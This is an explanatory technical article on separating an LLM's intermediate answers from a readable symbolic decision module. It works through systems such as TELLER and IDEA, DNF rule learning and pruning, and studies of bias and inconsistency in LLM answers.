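# Separating a Language Model's Answers from the Decision: Symbolic Decision Modules for Explainable and Controllable Judgements

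## What it means to separate a language model's answers from the decision

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer whatever text it receives. People also use LLMs to reach verdicts, such as whether a news story is false or whether a bank should approve a loan. The simplest way to get a verdict is direct prompting, where the user gives the model the case and asks for the answer. With a symbolic decision module, the LLM instead answers smaller questions about the case, and a separate component that people can read computes the verdict from those answers. That component might be a logical rule, a weighted sum of factors, a graph of arguments for and against, or a set of rules that people have written.

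Researchers separate a language model's answers from the decision because they distrust verdicts that nobody can check. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes such a system for decisions like loan approval, argues that LLMs give overconfident probabilities and that their stated reasons often differ from what determined the output. Experts also have no exact way to make one consideration count for less.

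### The two steps

Call the case x. The answering model, which is the LLM, reads x and produces a list of intermediate answers z. The decision module then computes the verdict y from z:

z = g(x), y = f(z)

The decision module never receives x, so everything about the case that affects the verdict has to pass through z. Anyone who has z and f can recompute y by hand.

Suppose a news item reports that a singer has cancelled a tour because of a secret illness. The answering model gets three yes/no questions:

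1. Does the message contain adequate background information?
2. Is that background information accurate and objective?
3. Does the message have an improper intention, such as a commercial purpose?

The decision module is a one-line rule that labels an item false if answer 2 is no, or if answer 1 is no and answer 3 is yes. The model answers yes, no, yes, so the verdict is "false" because of answer 2. An editor who knows that the background is sound can change answer 2 to yes, which changes the verdict to "true". Changing only answer 3 would leave the verdict "false".

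The questions come from *TELLER* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a system that uses eight questions taken from the published procedure of a Hong Kong fact-checking team. An LLM answers each question with a truth value from -1 (false) to 1 (true), and a layer of logical rules learned from labelled news turns these values into a verdict. On one collection of entertainment stories, the learned rule for "false" had only one condition after pruning, that the background information is not accurate and objective.

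He and colleagues write the same split in terms of probability. Their intermediate answers are factors, named considerations such as stable employment that are present or absent in a case. For a query Q, an outcome O and a combination of factor values **f**,

P(O | Q) = Σ P(O | **f**) · P(**f** | Q), summed over all combinations **f**.

The answering model estimates P(**f** | Q), the probability that this applicant has a particular combination of factors. The decision module supplies P(O | **f**), the probability of approval for anyone with that combination. The equation holds only if the factors are jointly sufficient, meaning that once their values are known, nothing else in the application would change the probability of approval. This is hard to achieve with a short list of yes/no factors. He and colleagues try to do so by having an LLM look for information in the case that no factor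 covers and add factors until it finds no more. If the LLM misses something important, two applicants who differ only in that respect get the same verdict.

Some systems produce intermediate answers but do not meet the definition. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe models that predict the verdict from both the intermediate answers and the raw input. A person can edit an answer in such a model, but the input still affects the verdict directly, so the edited answers do not fully determine it. A subtler failure is leakage, where an intermediate answer carries information beyond what its label describes. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), this can happen when developers train both steps together and the intermediate values are continuous numbers. For example, a value labelled "bone spur" may also encode other information about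 the diagnosis.

The equations also allow any question. A system whose only question was "Is this message false?" would satisfy them but amount to direct prompting. Two of the eight questions in TELLER are close to that. They give the LLM the message with any available background and ask whether it is true, and whether it is false. The degree of separation between answers and decision therefore depends on a system's questions as well as on how its parts are connected.

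One benefit of the split is that engineers can more easily trace a failure to a particular component. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) applies the split to an LLM system's choice of what to do next. In one experiment, the system booked calendar events from requests with missing details. One component judged whether the request was complete, a fixed rule determined whether to book or ask, and another component wrote the question. With LLaMA 3 (8B), a small open model, the system succeeded in 75% of runs when one detail was missing. In the main failures, the judgement and the decision to ask were both correct, but the question was about details the user had already given. When Sun restricted the questions to missing details and changed nothing else, the success rate rose to 100%.

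### Neighbouring designs

Chain of thought, the reasoning that an LLM writes out before it answers, may work through the same sub-questions. But one model writes both the steps and the verdict, and nothing forces the verdict to follow from the steps. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which it did not. Liu and colleagues tested a borderline case that has intermediate answers but no decision module. They showed GPT-3.5-turbo worked examples in which their system's questions and answers replaced the chain of thought, and then let the model give the verdict itself.

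Other methods fit an explanation to a model's decision afterwards. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes two that are widely used, LIME and SHAP. LIME varies the input slightly around one decision and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP uses ideas from cooperative game theory to estimate each input feature's contribution by comparing combinations of features. Both approximate the original model without changing it. Sawant and Krejčí report that classifiers with comparable accuracy on the same data can receive substantially different rankings of which features mattered. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the distance between such an approximation and the model's real logic a "fidelity gap". A decision module has no such gap, because a person can read the module that computes the verdict. However,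 the module explains only the step from answers to verdict. Why the LLM answered no to question 2 remains as obscure as it would be under direct prompting.

Filters also use readable rules, but only to block outputs. Guo and colleagues describe shielding, in which symbolic logic overrides unsafe actions that a neural network proposes. The network still produces every action that the shield allows, and nobody can read the reasons for those actions. A decision module computes every verdict using such rules, including the routine ones.

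The closest neighbour is the kind of system that Pan and colleagues built. Their LLM translates an entire problem into formal logic, including the facts, the rules and the question, and a solver (a program that carries out logical deduction) finds the answer. A statement that a light bulb glows whenever it is part of a complete circuit, for example, becomes

Complete(Circuit, True) ∧ Has(Circuit, LightBulb) → Glowing(LightBulb, True)

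The deduction is faithful as long as the translation is correct, and the method beat chain of thought by 18.4% on average across five sets of logic problems. But the LLM writes new rules for each problem, as well as the facts, so nobody can inspect the rules before a case arrives, and the LLM may write different rules for two similar cases. This hardly matters for logic puzzles, which include their own rules, but a loan application doesn't include the bank's lending standard, so the standard has to come from somewhere else.

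By that test, it doesn't matter who wrote the rules, as long as they are in place beforehand. *LLM-AR* (2025) describes a system that predicts the success of company founders. An LLM drafts the prediction rules and revises them during training, and ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, then applies them. The design counts as separated even though a language model wrote the decision module.

### Origins

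Readable decision rules are much older than LLMs. Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, reasoned from if–then rules that specialists had supplied. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the early 1970s, identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It could also show which rules had led to a diagnosis, as Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) recount in *Symbols and Neurons*, their review of symbolic explanation. They describe such systems as brittle in complex and noisy settings. Expert systems needed facts in the exact form their rules required, and could not extract them from a photograph or a page of prose. In newer designs, the LLM extracts those facts and puts them in the required form.

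The two-step form comes from work on images. Koh and colleagues trained a network to predict concepts that a specialist would recognise, and then to predict the final label from those concepts alone. For knee x-rays, it predicted ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used them to predict the severity of arthritis. They named the design a concept bottleneck model and credited earlier versions from 2009, which had fallen out of favour when ordinary networks became more accurate.

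Their own results on accuracy were mixed. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly smaller typical error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441 on the severity scale). On photographs of 200 bird species, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5%, while a bottleneck model whose two steps were trained together misclassified 19.9%. When the steps were trained independently, so that the concepts could not adapt to the final label, the bottleneck model misclassified 24.0%.

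Koh and colleagues needed concept labels for their training images, and such labels are expensive to collect. LLMs removed much of that expense for text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes Text Bottleneck Models, in which GPT-4 labels the concepts in a passage and the decision is a weighted sum of those labels, computed by a linear predictor. Each passage required several GPT-4 queries, which limited the experiments to 250 samples per dataset. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses simple adjectives as the concepts for recognising hate speech and replies to hate speech, on the grounds that LLMs are good at judging whether an adjective fits a text.

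### The "dual-system" label

Liu and colleagues call their answering model a "cognition system", their decision module a "decision system" and the whole a "dual-system framework". The label comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which divides human thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. TELLER likens deep learning to System 1 and symbolic methods to System 2. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) reports that Kahneman argued at an AI conference that year for a symbolic System 2 layer on top of deep learning.

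Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020), whom Liu and colleagues cite for the analogy, are more careful. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, they call it "a very loose parallel" and add that the two systems are metaphors for broad classes of information processing, not separate parts. They also note that human System 1 grasps basic causality and common sense, which they found missing from machine learning at the time.

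The parallel has since become even looser, because LLMs now do slow thinking too. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and describes them as emulating System 2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the System 2 label both to step-by-step inference and to symbolic tools. A reasoning model may deliberate at length over each of the three questions about the singer, while the one-line rule takes almost no time, so the slow thinking happens in the half that was meant to be fast. The decision module still differs from the model in that people can read it and it always gives the same verdict for the same answers.

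### What advocates claim, and how to measure it

Advocates claim better explanation, better control and better reliability.

Better explanation means a person can see which answers produced the verdict and how. A symbolic form does not guarantee this. Stan and colleagues stress that whether people understand a rule depends on its length, layout and term names. Liu and colleagues had to prune their learned rules because the full set was too large to study.

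Better control means that changing an answer, a weight or a rule affects verdicts as intended. He et al. promise edits with "mathematically precise effects", which are not possible with instructions in a prompt.

Better reliability means that the verdicts are right more often, or stay right where direct prompting fails. It does not follow from the other two, since a readable rule can turn wrong answers into wrong verdicts. Liu and colleagues expect a gain because a rule with several alternative conditions can still reach the right verdict when one answer is wrong. But the rule cannot use information that the questions leave out, which may make its verdicts less reliable.

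Tests of reliability mostly use a few standard measures, including accuracy and macro-F1. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the verdict matches the correct label. Macro-F1 first gives each label a score that combines two shares: how many of the cases given that label were correct, and how many of the cases that should have received it did. It then averages these scores with equal weight, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The two measures can differ widely when a model does much worse on one label than on the other. In one of Liu and colleagues' direct-prompting tests, on entertainment news, FLAN-T5-xxl reached an accuracy of 68.9% but a macro-F1 of 52.8%.

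Developers fit the rules or weights to training data, then measure the result on test data, which are separate cases they held back. In a test on a new domain, the test cases come from a different subject or source than the training cases. Accuracy can be much lower on a new domain. BERT, an older and smaller language model, classified 82% of the entertainment stories correctly after training on stories of the same kind, but 47% after training on political and COVID-19 news.

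## Turning a case into questions and numerical answers

A decision module needs a fixed list of questions and a number for each answer. Designers choose the questions, or have an LLM propose them. The answering model then responds to each question for a given case, and a formula or a table of values converts its responses into numbers. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to a wrong verdict.

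### Where the questions come from

The procedure behind TELLER's eight questions belongs to the Hong Kong team HKBU Fact Check and has seven steps, from selecting claims to publishing and correcting reports. Liu and colleagues left out claim selection, the fact-checkers' checks on their own objectivity, and publication. They turned the remaining four steps into these yes/no templates:

1. Given the background information, is this statement from the message true?
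2. Given the background information, is the whole message true?
3. Does the message contain adequate background information?
4. Is the background information in the message accurate and objective?
5. Has someone deliberately left out content in a way that distorts the meaning?
6. Does the message have an improper intention, such as a political motive?
7. Does the publisher have a history of publishing with improper intentions?
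8. Given the background information, is the whole message false?

The system fills in each template from the case. Template 1 can produce several questions, because GPT-3.5-turbo first lists the claims in the message that need checking and the system then turns each one into a question. The decision module takes a fixed number of answers per template. If there are too many claims, the system picks some at random, and if there are too few, it fills the empty places with 0, the truth value for "unknown".

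Turning the fact-checking procedure into questions for an LLM loses some of its steps. HKBU's fact-checkers search for press releases and research reports, contact the person who made the claim, and consult experts if necessary. TELLER asks the LLM for the result of that work, but the LLM has only its training and any background it is given. On LIAR, a collection of political statements, TELLER with Llama 2 (13B) classified 66.0% correctly without outside evidence and 82.5% with evidence that human fact-checkers had gathered. But when Liu and colleagues added search results filtered by GPT-3.5-turbo, performance on three other news collections fell slightly.

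Many decisions have no published procedure from which to take the factors. In *BIRD*, a forerunner of IDEA, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) have an LLM propose them instead. They found that asking directly for a list of factors gave incomplete results. So they first ask the LLM for sentences describing familiar situations that would make an outcome more likely, then have it condense those sentences into factors. IDEA uses the same method with 20 situations. For a loan, the situations might include an applicant who has held the same job for ten years and an applicant with a permanent contract. Both would condense into "stable employment".

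An LLM then checks the factors in two ways. The discriminability check requires the two values of a factor to support different outcomes. Feng and colleagues give vehicle colour as a factor that fails, because no colour favours either outcome. In IDEA's coverage check, the LLM looks for information in a case that no factor captures. In one of He and colleagues' example prompts, the factors covered a company's budget limits but not the growing demand for its cloud service. The LLM proposed demand growth as a new factor, with rapid growth favouring investment now and slow growth favouring delay.

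The two systems differ in what the LLM is shown while it builds the list. Feng and colleagues show it only the general scenario, so that the details of one case can't steer the choice of factors. They want to avoid shortcuts such as "charging stations are normally built in higher-income neighborhoods". IDEA's coverage check uses particular cases, so it loses some of that protection, but it can find considerations that nobody would have thought of from the general scenario alone.

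### Why coverage matters

Coverage is the condition that the factors be jointly sufficient. For a scenario S (such as loan approval), the specific conditions C of one case, and the factor values **f** that follow from C, He and colleagues write it as

P(O | C, S) = P(O | **f**)

When the factors fall short of this, adjusting the weights or rules can't solve the problem. The only remedy is another question.

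He and colleagues compared the LLM's factors with those named by human experts. Three credit analysts, who had not seen the LLM's factors, named nine for German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan cases. The LLM had named seven, six of which were also on the analysts' list. The paper reports an overlap of 85.7%, which is six of the LLM's seven, but the LLM found only two thirds of the analysts' nine. It missed the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, regional economic conditions and the quality of the guarantor. Adding these raised accuracy by 2.3%.

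That modest gain suggests that the LLM had found most of the factors that mattered, and a removal experiment supports this. Leaving out a single factor and retraining lowered accuracy by 3.2% on average, though leaving out employment stability lowered it by 8.4%. Correlated factors can partly replace one another. Removing 30% of the factors reduced accuracy on German Credit from 68.9% to 64.8%, and removing half reduced it to 54.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

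Individual cases can still go wrong. One applicant for a €5,000 loan had been a customer for 15 years. No factor recorded this, and IDEA put the probability of approval at only 0.67, though the loan was approved. The coverage check should catch this kind of omission, because the 15 years were in the application. In another case, IDEA gave a technology stock a 0.81 probability of rising, and it fell. The options market had shown warning signs, but the LLM had no access to options data. The factors still passed the coverage check, because it compares them only with the text of the case, which didn't include that data either.

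### From a yes or no to a number

TELLER ends each question with "Yes or No? Response:". With an open model, whose internal values users can read, the system looks up the raw scores (logits) that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Writing these as v_Yes and v_No, Liu and colleagues compute the truth value as

μ = 2e^(v_Yes) / (e^(v_Yes) + e^(v_No)) − 1

The fraction is the share of the two words' total weight that falls on "Yes", and the rest of the formula rescales it from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 1. If "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores 1, then e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the fraction is about 0.73 and μ ≈ 0.46. Equal scores give μ = 0.

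Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.46. The formula leaves out all other words. This is useful when a model tends to begin with something irrelevant, but a model about to write "It depends" can then get the same truth value as one that was very likely to answer yes or no.

Closed models such as GPT-3.5-turbo don't show these scores. For them the system asks the same question m times and counts the replies:

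μ = 2m_Yes / (m_No + m_Yes) − 1

Eight yes replies and two no replies give a truth value of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. This measurement is cruder because ten replies can produce only eleven different truth values, and the results vary considerably by chance. If 80% of a model's replies would be yes in the long run, the truth value from ten replies has a standard error of about 0.25.

Counting replies also relies on the model varying its answers to hard questions, and models may not vary them enough. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared likelihood judgements from people and models on 210 everyday inferences, with at least 25 people judging each. The models generally agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely. They did much worse on the uncertain cases, and their repeated answers almost never varied as much as the answers of different people. If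 the same is true of yes/no questions, a question that divides people could still get ten identical replies and a truth value of 1 or −1.

A truth value of 0.6 means that the model said yes in 80% of its replies. Neither formula measures how often the answer is right, so calibration, meaning whether such answers are correct 80% of the time, would need separate testing.

### Asking for a word or a percentage

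Yes/no questions suit factors that are present or absent. To build their decision modules, BIRD and IDEA also need the LLM to judge how likely an outcome is, given a hypothetical combination of factors. The LLM answers with a verbal probability on a seven-step scale: very unlikely, unlikely, somewhat unlikely, neutral, somewhat likely, likely and very likely. He and colleagues argue that LLMs use such words more consistently than exact figures because the words are common in the human text they learn from, while precise probabilities are rare.

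To test this, they compared pairs of combinations in which one had all the favourable factors of the other and at least one more. The better combination should get a reply at least as high on the scale. This held for 87.6% of the 7,680 pairs, ranging from 80.8% for the smallest model on stock movements to 94.2% for the largest on common-sense questions. The test is lenient because ties count as agreement, so a model that replied "neutral" to everything would score 100%.

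Even if the words come out in the right order, someone has to choose a number for each. Feng et al. assign 0%, 20%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 100%. He et al. start from a scale in the psychological literature (5%, 15%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 85% and 95%) and adjust the numbers while fitting the decision module. "Somewhat likely" therefore means 60% in Feng et al.'s system and starts at 70% in He et al.'s.

Models don't all agree with people about these words either. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number for each of eleven expressions. On average the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but they tended to give higher numbers for all except "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". "Possible" was the least stable, averaging about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

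Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked what number that word represented. The average error ranged from 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 to 27.7 for Llama 3 (8B). Always answering 50 would produce an average error of 25, so for the weakest models the words carried almost no usable information about the number. A table of values that works for one answering model may therefore be wrong for another. This is a reason to fit the values to each model rather than copy them from studies of people.

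Asking a model directly for a percentage can produce answers that are too coarse. Feng and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 how likely a charging station was to be built at each of four locations, and the answers fell into two tied pairs, even though the conditions differed. Stated percentages also crowd towards the ends of the scale. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how often models answered 5% or less, or 95% or more, about statements describing everyday scenes. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them reduced the share of these extreme answers in all 15 model configurations, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points.

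Extreme answers are a problem for a decision module. If a model already puts a statement at 100%, a strong new reason in its favour can't raise the number. But in most configurations, averaging also made the models respond less to new information, by up to 13.7 points. Jhang had no correct probabilities to compare the models' answers with, so the results can't show which method came closer to the truth.

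In the same experiments, when a new sentence made a statement more or less likely, the single estimates moved in the right direction by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. This is good evidence that stated percentages carry information, but it doesn't show that 70% from one model is comparable with 70% from another.

### When the case leaves the answer open

A real case may omit information, such as the publisher of a news message or a loan applicant's savings. TELLER's formulas have no separate value for "the text doesn't say". The model can only lean towards yes or no, and if it does neither, the truth value is 0, the same as for an empty place in the list. The decision module therefore can't distinguish strong but evenly balanced evidence from a question that nobody asked.

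IDEA adds a third possible answer. The LLM uses only the information in the text to decide whether the case makes each factor positive, makes it negative, or leaves it undetermined. In the IDEA study, three people labeled 150 instances the same way. Qwen-3-32B agreed with them 91.5% of the time on whether the case settled a factor and 86.3% of the time on the three-way choice. The smaller Qwen-3-8B agreed 85.8% and 79.1% of the time, respectively.

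These figures are for single factors, and a verdict depends on several. If a case has six factors and errors are independent, 86.3% accuracy per factor means all six are right in only about 41% of cases. The true share is probably higher because errors are likely to cluster in difficult cases. A mistake about a minor factor also may not change the verdict. The 150 instances came from common-sense, planning and timing questions, and none from the loan or stock data, where the factors are more technical.

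When a case leaves a factor undetermined, IDEA has the LLM fill it in 50 times with values that are plausible given what the case does state, then averages the resulting probabilities. It fills in all the missing factors together, which preserves links between them, such as the tendency of people with high incomes to have stable jobs. Feng and colleagues use a simpler method that treats the factors as independent and so loses those links. In both systems, the verdict then rests partly on what the LLM considers typical of similar cases, so a person who reads the intermediate answers needs to know which ones came from the application and which the LLM guessed.

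Misreading the text is a more basic failure. One instance read: "The executive dismissed the proposal without reviewing the supporting data." Qwen-3-4B marked the factor "decision-maker engaged in thorough evaluation" as positive, apparently because the sentence contained words like "proposal" and "data." Qwen-3-32B got it right. He and colleagues sampled wrong verdicts and traced 58.4% of the smaller model's errors to this step, compared with 31.6% of the larger model's.

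### Biased and unsteady answers

An answering model can also be consistently wrong in the same direction. Liu and colleagues noticed that one of TELLER's learned rules for entertainment news treated adequate background information as evidence against a story being true. They found that the LLM had given the question about background information a negative truth value for most of the real stories. They suggest the cause may be a preference of the LLM itself.

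A later paper, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), makes that plausible. It compared neutral questions that offer two options, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void, with yes/no versions such as "Is this clause valid?" In English, the yes/no wording increased the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203% across five models. With GPT-4o, they rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394. When the question became "Do you disagree that...?", four of the five models still answered "no" more often, although "no" now meant agreement. The models seem to favour the word itself. All the texts were legal documents, and Braun found no consistent direction in German or Polish.

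Nobody has tested whether this explains TELLER's result. But a bias towards answering "no" would not cancel out across TELLER's eight questions. "No" counts against a message when the question is about adequate background, and in its favour when the question is about improper intentions. Designers could ask about the same point with questions worded in opposite ways, or offer two neutral options. They could also let the decision module learn from examples that a "no" to a particular question means little. A module with hand-written rules lacks this correction unless someone adds it.

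Wording affects individual answers too. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions, with settings that removed random variation. Human annotators confirmed that 92–98% of the paraphrases they checked had exactly the same meaning as the original. Average accuracy typically changed by 5 percentage points or less. But depending on the model and test, up to 23% of questions got a different result in their original wording than in the majority of versions, and up to 47% got conflicting results across their versions.

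Average accuracy can hide this. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-4.1's accuracy by majority vote was only 1.2 points lower than with the original wording, but 21% of the questions got conflicting results. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly found that 15–30% of questions received two or more different answers across paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues found that larger models and models that reason before answering were more consistent, though not completely so. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better. But their questions had definite answers, and "Is the background information adequate?" leaves more room for doubt.

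A system like TELLER uses the same templates for every case, which removes one source of variation but means that an unlucky wording affects every case. The case text still varies, so two applicants with the same finances may describe them differently and get different truth values, which the decision module will treat as a real difference. The phrase that introduces a fact can also change the result. When Jhang replaced "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that", the same information moved the estimates 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of 15 configurations. Some discount for hearsay is sensible, but a designer may not expect the phrasing of a case file to change the input to a rule.

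Asking each question in several ways and combining the replies makes the result less dependent on one wording, but it requires more queries and doesn't reliably make the answer more correct. In Faghih and colleagues' experiments, majority votes over paraphrases were usually about as accurate as the original wording or slightly less accurate.

How much inconsistent LLM answers reduce a system's accuracy depends on its decision module. He and colleagues tested this in IDEA by randomly changing some of the LLM's verbal probabilities to a neighbouring word before fitting the module. With 10% of the replies changed, accuracy on five datasets fell by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points, and with 30% changed it fell by 5.5 to 7.9. Random errors of this kind partly average out over 256 replies, but a consistent bias towards one answer, like the one Braun measured, does not.

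## Deciding by logical rules learned from examples

The rule for the singer's cancelled tour labelled a story false if its background information was inaccurate, or if the background was inadequate and the message had an improper intention. Logicians call this shape disjunctive normal form (DNF), meaning an "or" of "ands". With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the rule is

false = ¬accurate ∨ (¬adequate ∧ improper)

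The parts on either side of the "or" are clauses, and the answer is yes if at least one clause is satisfied. Any yes/no rule can be written this way by listing the combinations of answers that lead to yes. The hard part is finding a short rule that works. Each of TELLER's eight questions can appear in a clause, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3⁸ − 1 = 6,560 possible clauses, and a rule can combine any number of them.

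TELLER learns its rules from labelled news using a DNF layer, a small neural network whose units gradually come to behave like "and" and "or". The design comes from *pix2rule* (Cingillioglu and Russo, 2021), which used it to learn rules about images. Liu and colleagues adapted it to the graded truth values that an LLM supplies.

### A trainable "and"

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments to numerical weights, so a small adjustment has to produce a small change in the output. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because a condition is either in a clause or not. Fuzzy logic does, by using truth values between 0 and 1, and it often computes "and" by multiplying them. But with many conditions the product is close to zero whatever the weights are, so the network can learn almost nothing from it. Cingillioglu and Russo wanted an operation without this weakness.

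In their design, each unit multiplies every truth value μ_j by a learned weight w_j. A negative weight reverses the answer, which is how the layer expresses "not". In TELLER's version the unit then computes

output = tanh(Σ w_j μ_j + β)

β = δ(max|w_j μ_j| − Σ|w_j μ_j|)

The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1 and keeps its sign. A positive output counts as true. The number δ sets the unit's behaviour. At δ = 0, the correction β is zero and the unit is an ordinary weighted sum. The unit acts as an "and" at δ = 1 and as an "or" at δ = −1.

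For example, suppose an "and" has two conditions whose weighted values w_j μ_j are 1.6 and 1.2. Their sum is 2.8 and β is 1.6 − 2.8 = −1.2, so the output is tanh(1.6), about 0.92, which is true. If the second condition is instead false, with a weighted value of −1.2, the sum is 0.4. β is still −1.2, so the output is tanh(−0.8), about −0.66, which is false, whereas an ordinary weighted sum would have stayed positive at 0.4.

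The general behaviour is easier to see with the terms sorted by sign. Let T be the total size of the true terms and F the total size of the false ones. Then Σ w_j μ_j = T − F and Σ|w_j μ_j| = T + F, so with δ = 1 the number inside tanh is

T − F + max − (T + F) = max − 2F

T cancels out, so no number of true conditions can outweigh a false one. For an "or", the same steps give tanh(2T − max).

However, an "and" computed as tanh(max − 2F) is true whenever F, the total size of the false terms, is less than half of max, the size of the largest term. With values of 1.6 and −0.4, the output is tanh(0.8), about 0.66, so the unit is true even though its second condition is false. Someone reading the rule as "A and B" would expect it to be false. Similarly, an "or" can be false when one of its alternatives is true. A true alternative of size 0.4 and a false one of size 1.6 give tanh(−0.8), which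 is false.

A term can be small because the LLM was close to undecided. Ignoring its slight "no" is then arguably sensible, because Liu and colleagues want the rules to work even when some answers are wrong. A term can also be small because the weight is small. The unit may then ignore even a confident "no", in which case the written rule overstates how much that condition matters.

In TELLER, an unknown answer has a truth value of 0 and doesn't affect a unit. In the original layer it did, because Cingillioglu and Russo computed β from the weights alone, so an unknown answer counted half as much against an "and" as a false one. TELLER needs the change because it fills empty places in its list of claims with zeros, which would otherwise push clauses towards false. The drawback is that a missing answer can't block a clause. For example, if a clause requires accurate background and an honest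 intention, and the LLM's answer about the intention has a truth value of exactly 0, accurate background alone satisfies the clause.

### Making the written rule match the computed one

To make the unit follow ordinary logic, Cingillioglu and Russo rounded the weights after training, setting every weight above some threshold to 6 or −6 and every other weight to 0. This works if the answers are also exactly 1 or −1, because all remaining terms then have the same size and a single false one gives 6 − 12 = −6. But rounding can make the rule much less accurate. In one image task with 100 training examples, a network built from these layers classified 98% of test images correctly before rounding and 51% afterwards, which is about what guessing would achieve. With 5,000 examples, accuracy fell from 99% to 92%.

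One cause is that a single unit can contain several rules at once, as *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) shows. Its example is an "and" unit with two weights of size 6 and three of size 2. The unit is true as long as the weights of its false conditions total less than 3 in size, so it requires both conditions with weight 6 and at least two of the three with weight 2. Rounding turns this into a clause that requires all five conditions. The accurate translation is three clauses, each requiring both weight-6 conditions and a different pair of the weight-2 conditions.

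Splitting units in this way lowered performance less than rounding did on nine of ten datasets. On a set of mushroom descriptions, for example, splitting lowered the F1 score (the per-label score that macro-F1 averages) by 0.029, while rounding lowered it by 0.316. The resulting rule sets were also short enough to read. For health survey data on diabetes, the method produced about 28 rules with two conditions each on average, while a decision tree trained on the same data had more than 31,000 branches. But trees optimised for small size were about as compact as the rules on the two datasets where Baugh and colleagues report them.

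The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of conditions in a unit, though this is manageable for eight questions. The method also assumes that every answer is exactly 1 or −1. TELLER's answers can fall anywhere between those values, so the conditions a unit can ignore change from case to case, and no fixed list of clauses reproduces the unit exactly.

For the rules they published, Liu and colleagues instead replaced the maximum in β with a constant, 0.0001, to reduce the number of clauses. An "and" is then false as soon as the weights of its false terms total more than 0.00005, which is almost strict logic. But a satisfied "and" now outputs only about 0.0001, while a failed one can come close to −1.

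### Training and pruning

TELLER can apply its first template to several claims in one message, and the DNF layer gives all of those answers the same weight, so the order of the claims makes no difference. Because the answers share a weight, a positive weight in an "and" clause requires every claim to be true, and a negative weight requires every claim to be false. To express "at least one claim is false", a rule has to negate a whole clause.

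The answers feed between 10 and 50 "and" units, which feed one "or" unit for each label. Training adjusts the module's weights over 30 passes through the training stories to reduce the error between its output and the correct label. The LLM doesn't change. The value of δ moves to 1 or −1 during the first 15 passes, so each unit starts close to a weighted sum, in which every answer affects the output, and only later acts as a logical "and" or "or".

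With 50 "and" units, eight questions and two labels, the layer has 500 weights. Liu and colleagues prune it as follows:

1. Remove a clause from a label's rule if performance drops by less than 0.005.
2. Delete clauses that no label uses any more.
3. Remove parts of the remaining "ands" on the same condition.
4. Delete links to clauses that are now empty, and test the links to the "or" units again.
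5. Repeat until the set of rules stops changing.

The allowance applies to each removal, so small losses may add up. When two parts do the same job, the algorithm is likely to remove the one it tests first, even though it could have kept that one and removed the other. The surviving rules describe a simpler module that performs about as well as the trained one. They explain a particular verdict only if the pruned module produced it.

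### Reading the rules for entertainment news

For GossipCop, the collection of entertainment stories, the pruned rules with Llama 2 (13B) as the answering model were:

- "True" holds if at least one of two clauses fails. Clause A says that the background is adequate, the intention is improper and the message is false. Clause B says the same and adds that the message is not true.
- "False" holds if the background information is not accurate and objective.

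Clause A is redundant because B contains all of A's conditions, so B fails whenever A fails. The rule for "true" therefore reduces to "B fails". A story counts as true if the LLM judges it true, doesn't judge it false, finds the background inadequate, or finds no improper intention.

The redundant clause survived because pruning tests performance and doesn't check for logical redundancy. An "or" unit computes its output from the total size of its true terms, so two failed clauses give "true" a higher score than one does. Deleting clause A would therefore leave the rule logically equivalent but could change verdicts.

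Both rules can also hold at once. In the singer's story, the background was adequate but inaccurate and the intention was improper. If the LLM also judges the message false, only the rule for "false" holds. If it finds no improper intention, both rules hold, so the rules as written don't settle the label, and the system chooses the one with the higher numerical output. If both layers use the constant 0.0001, that label will almost always be "true", because its rule holds when clauses fail, and failed clauses have large outputs, while the rule for "false" holds when a clause is satisfied, and a satisfied clause has a tiny output.

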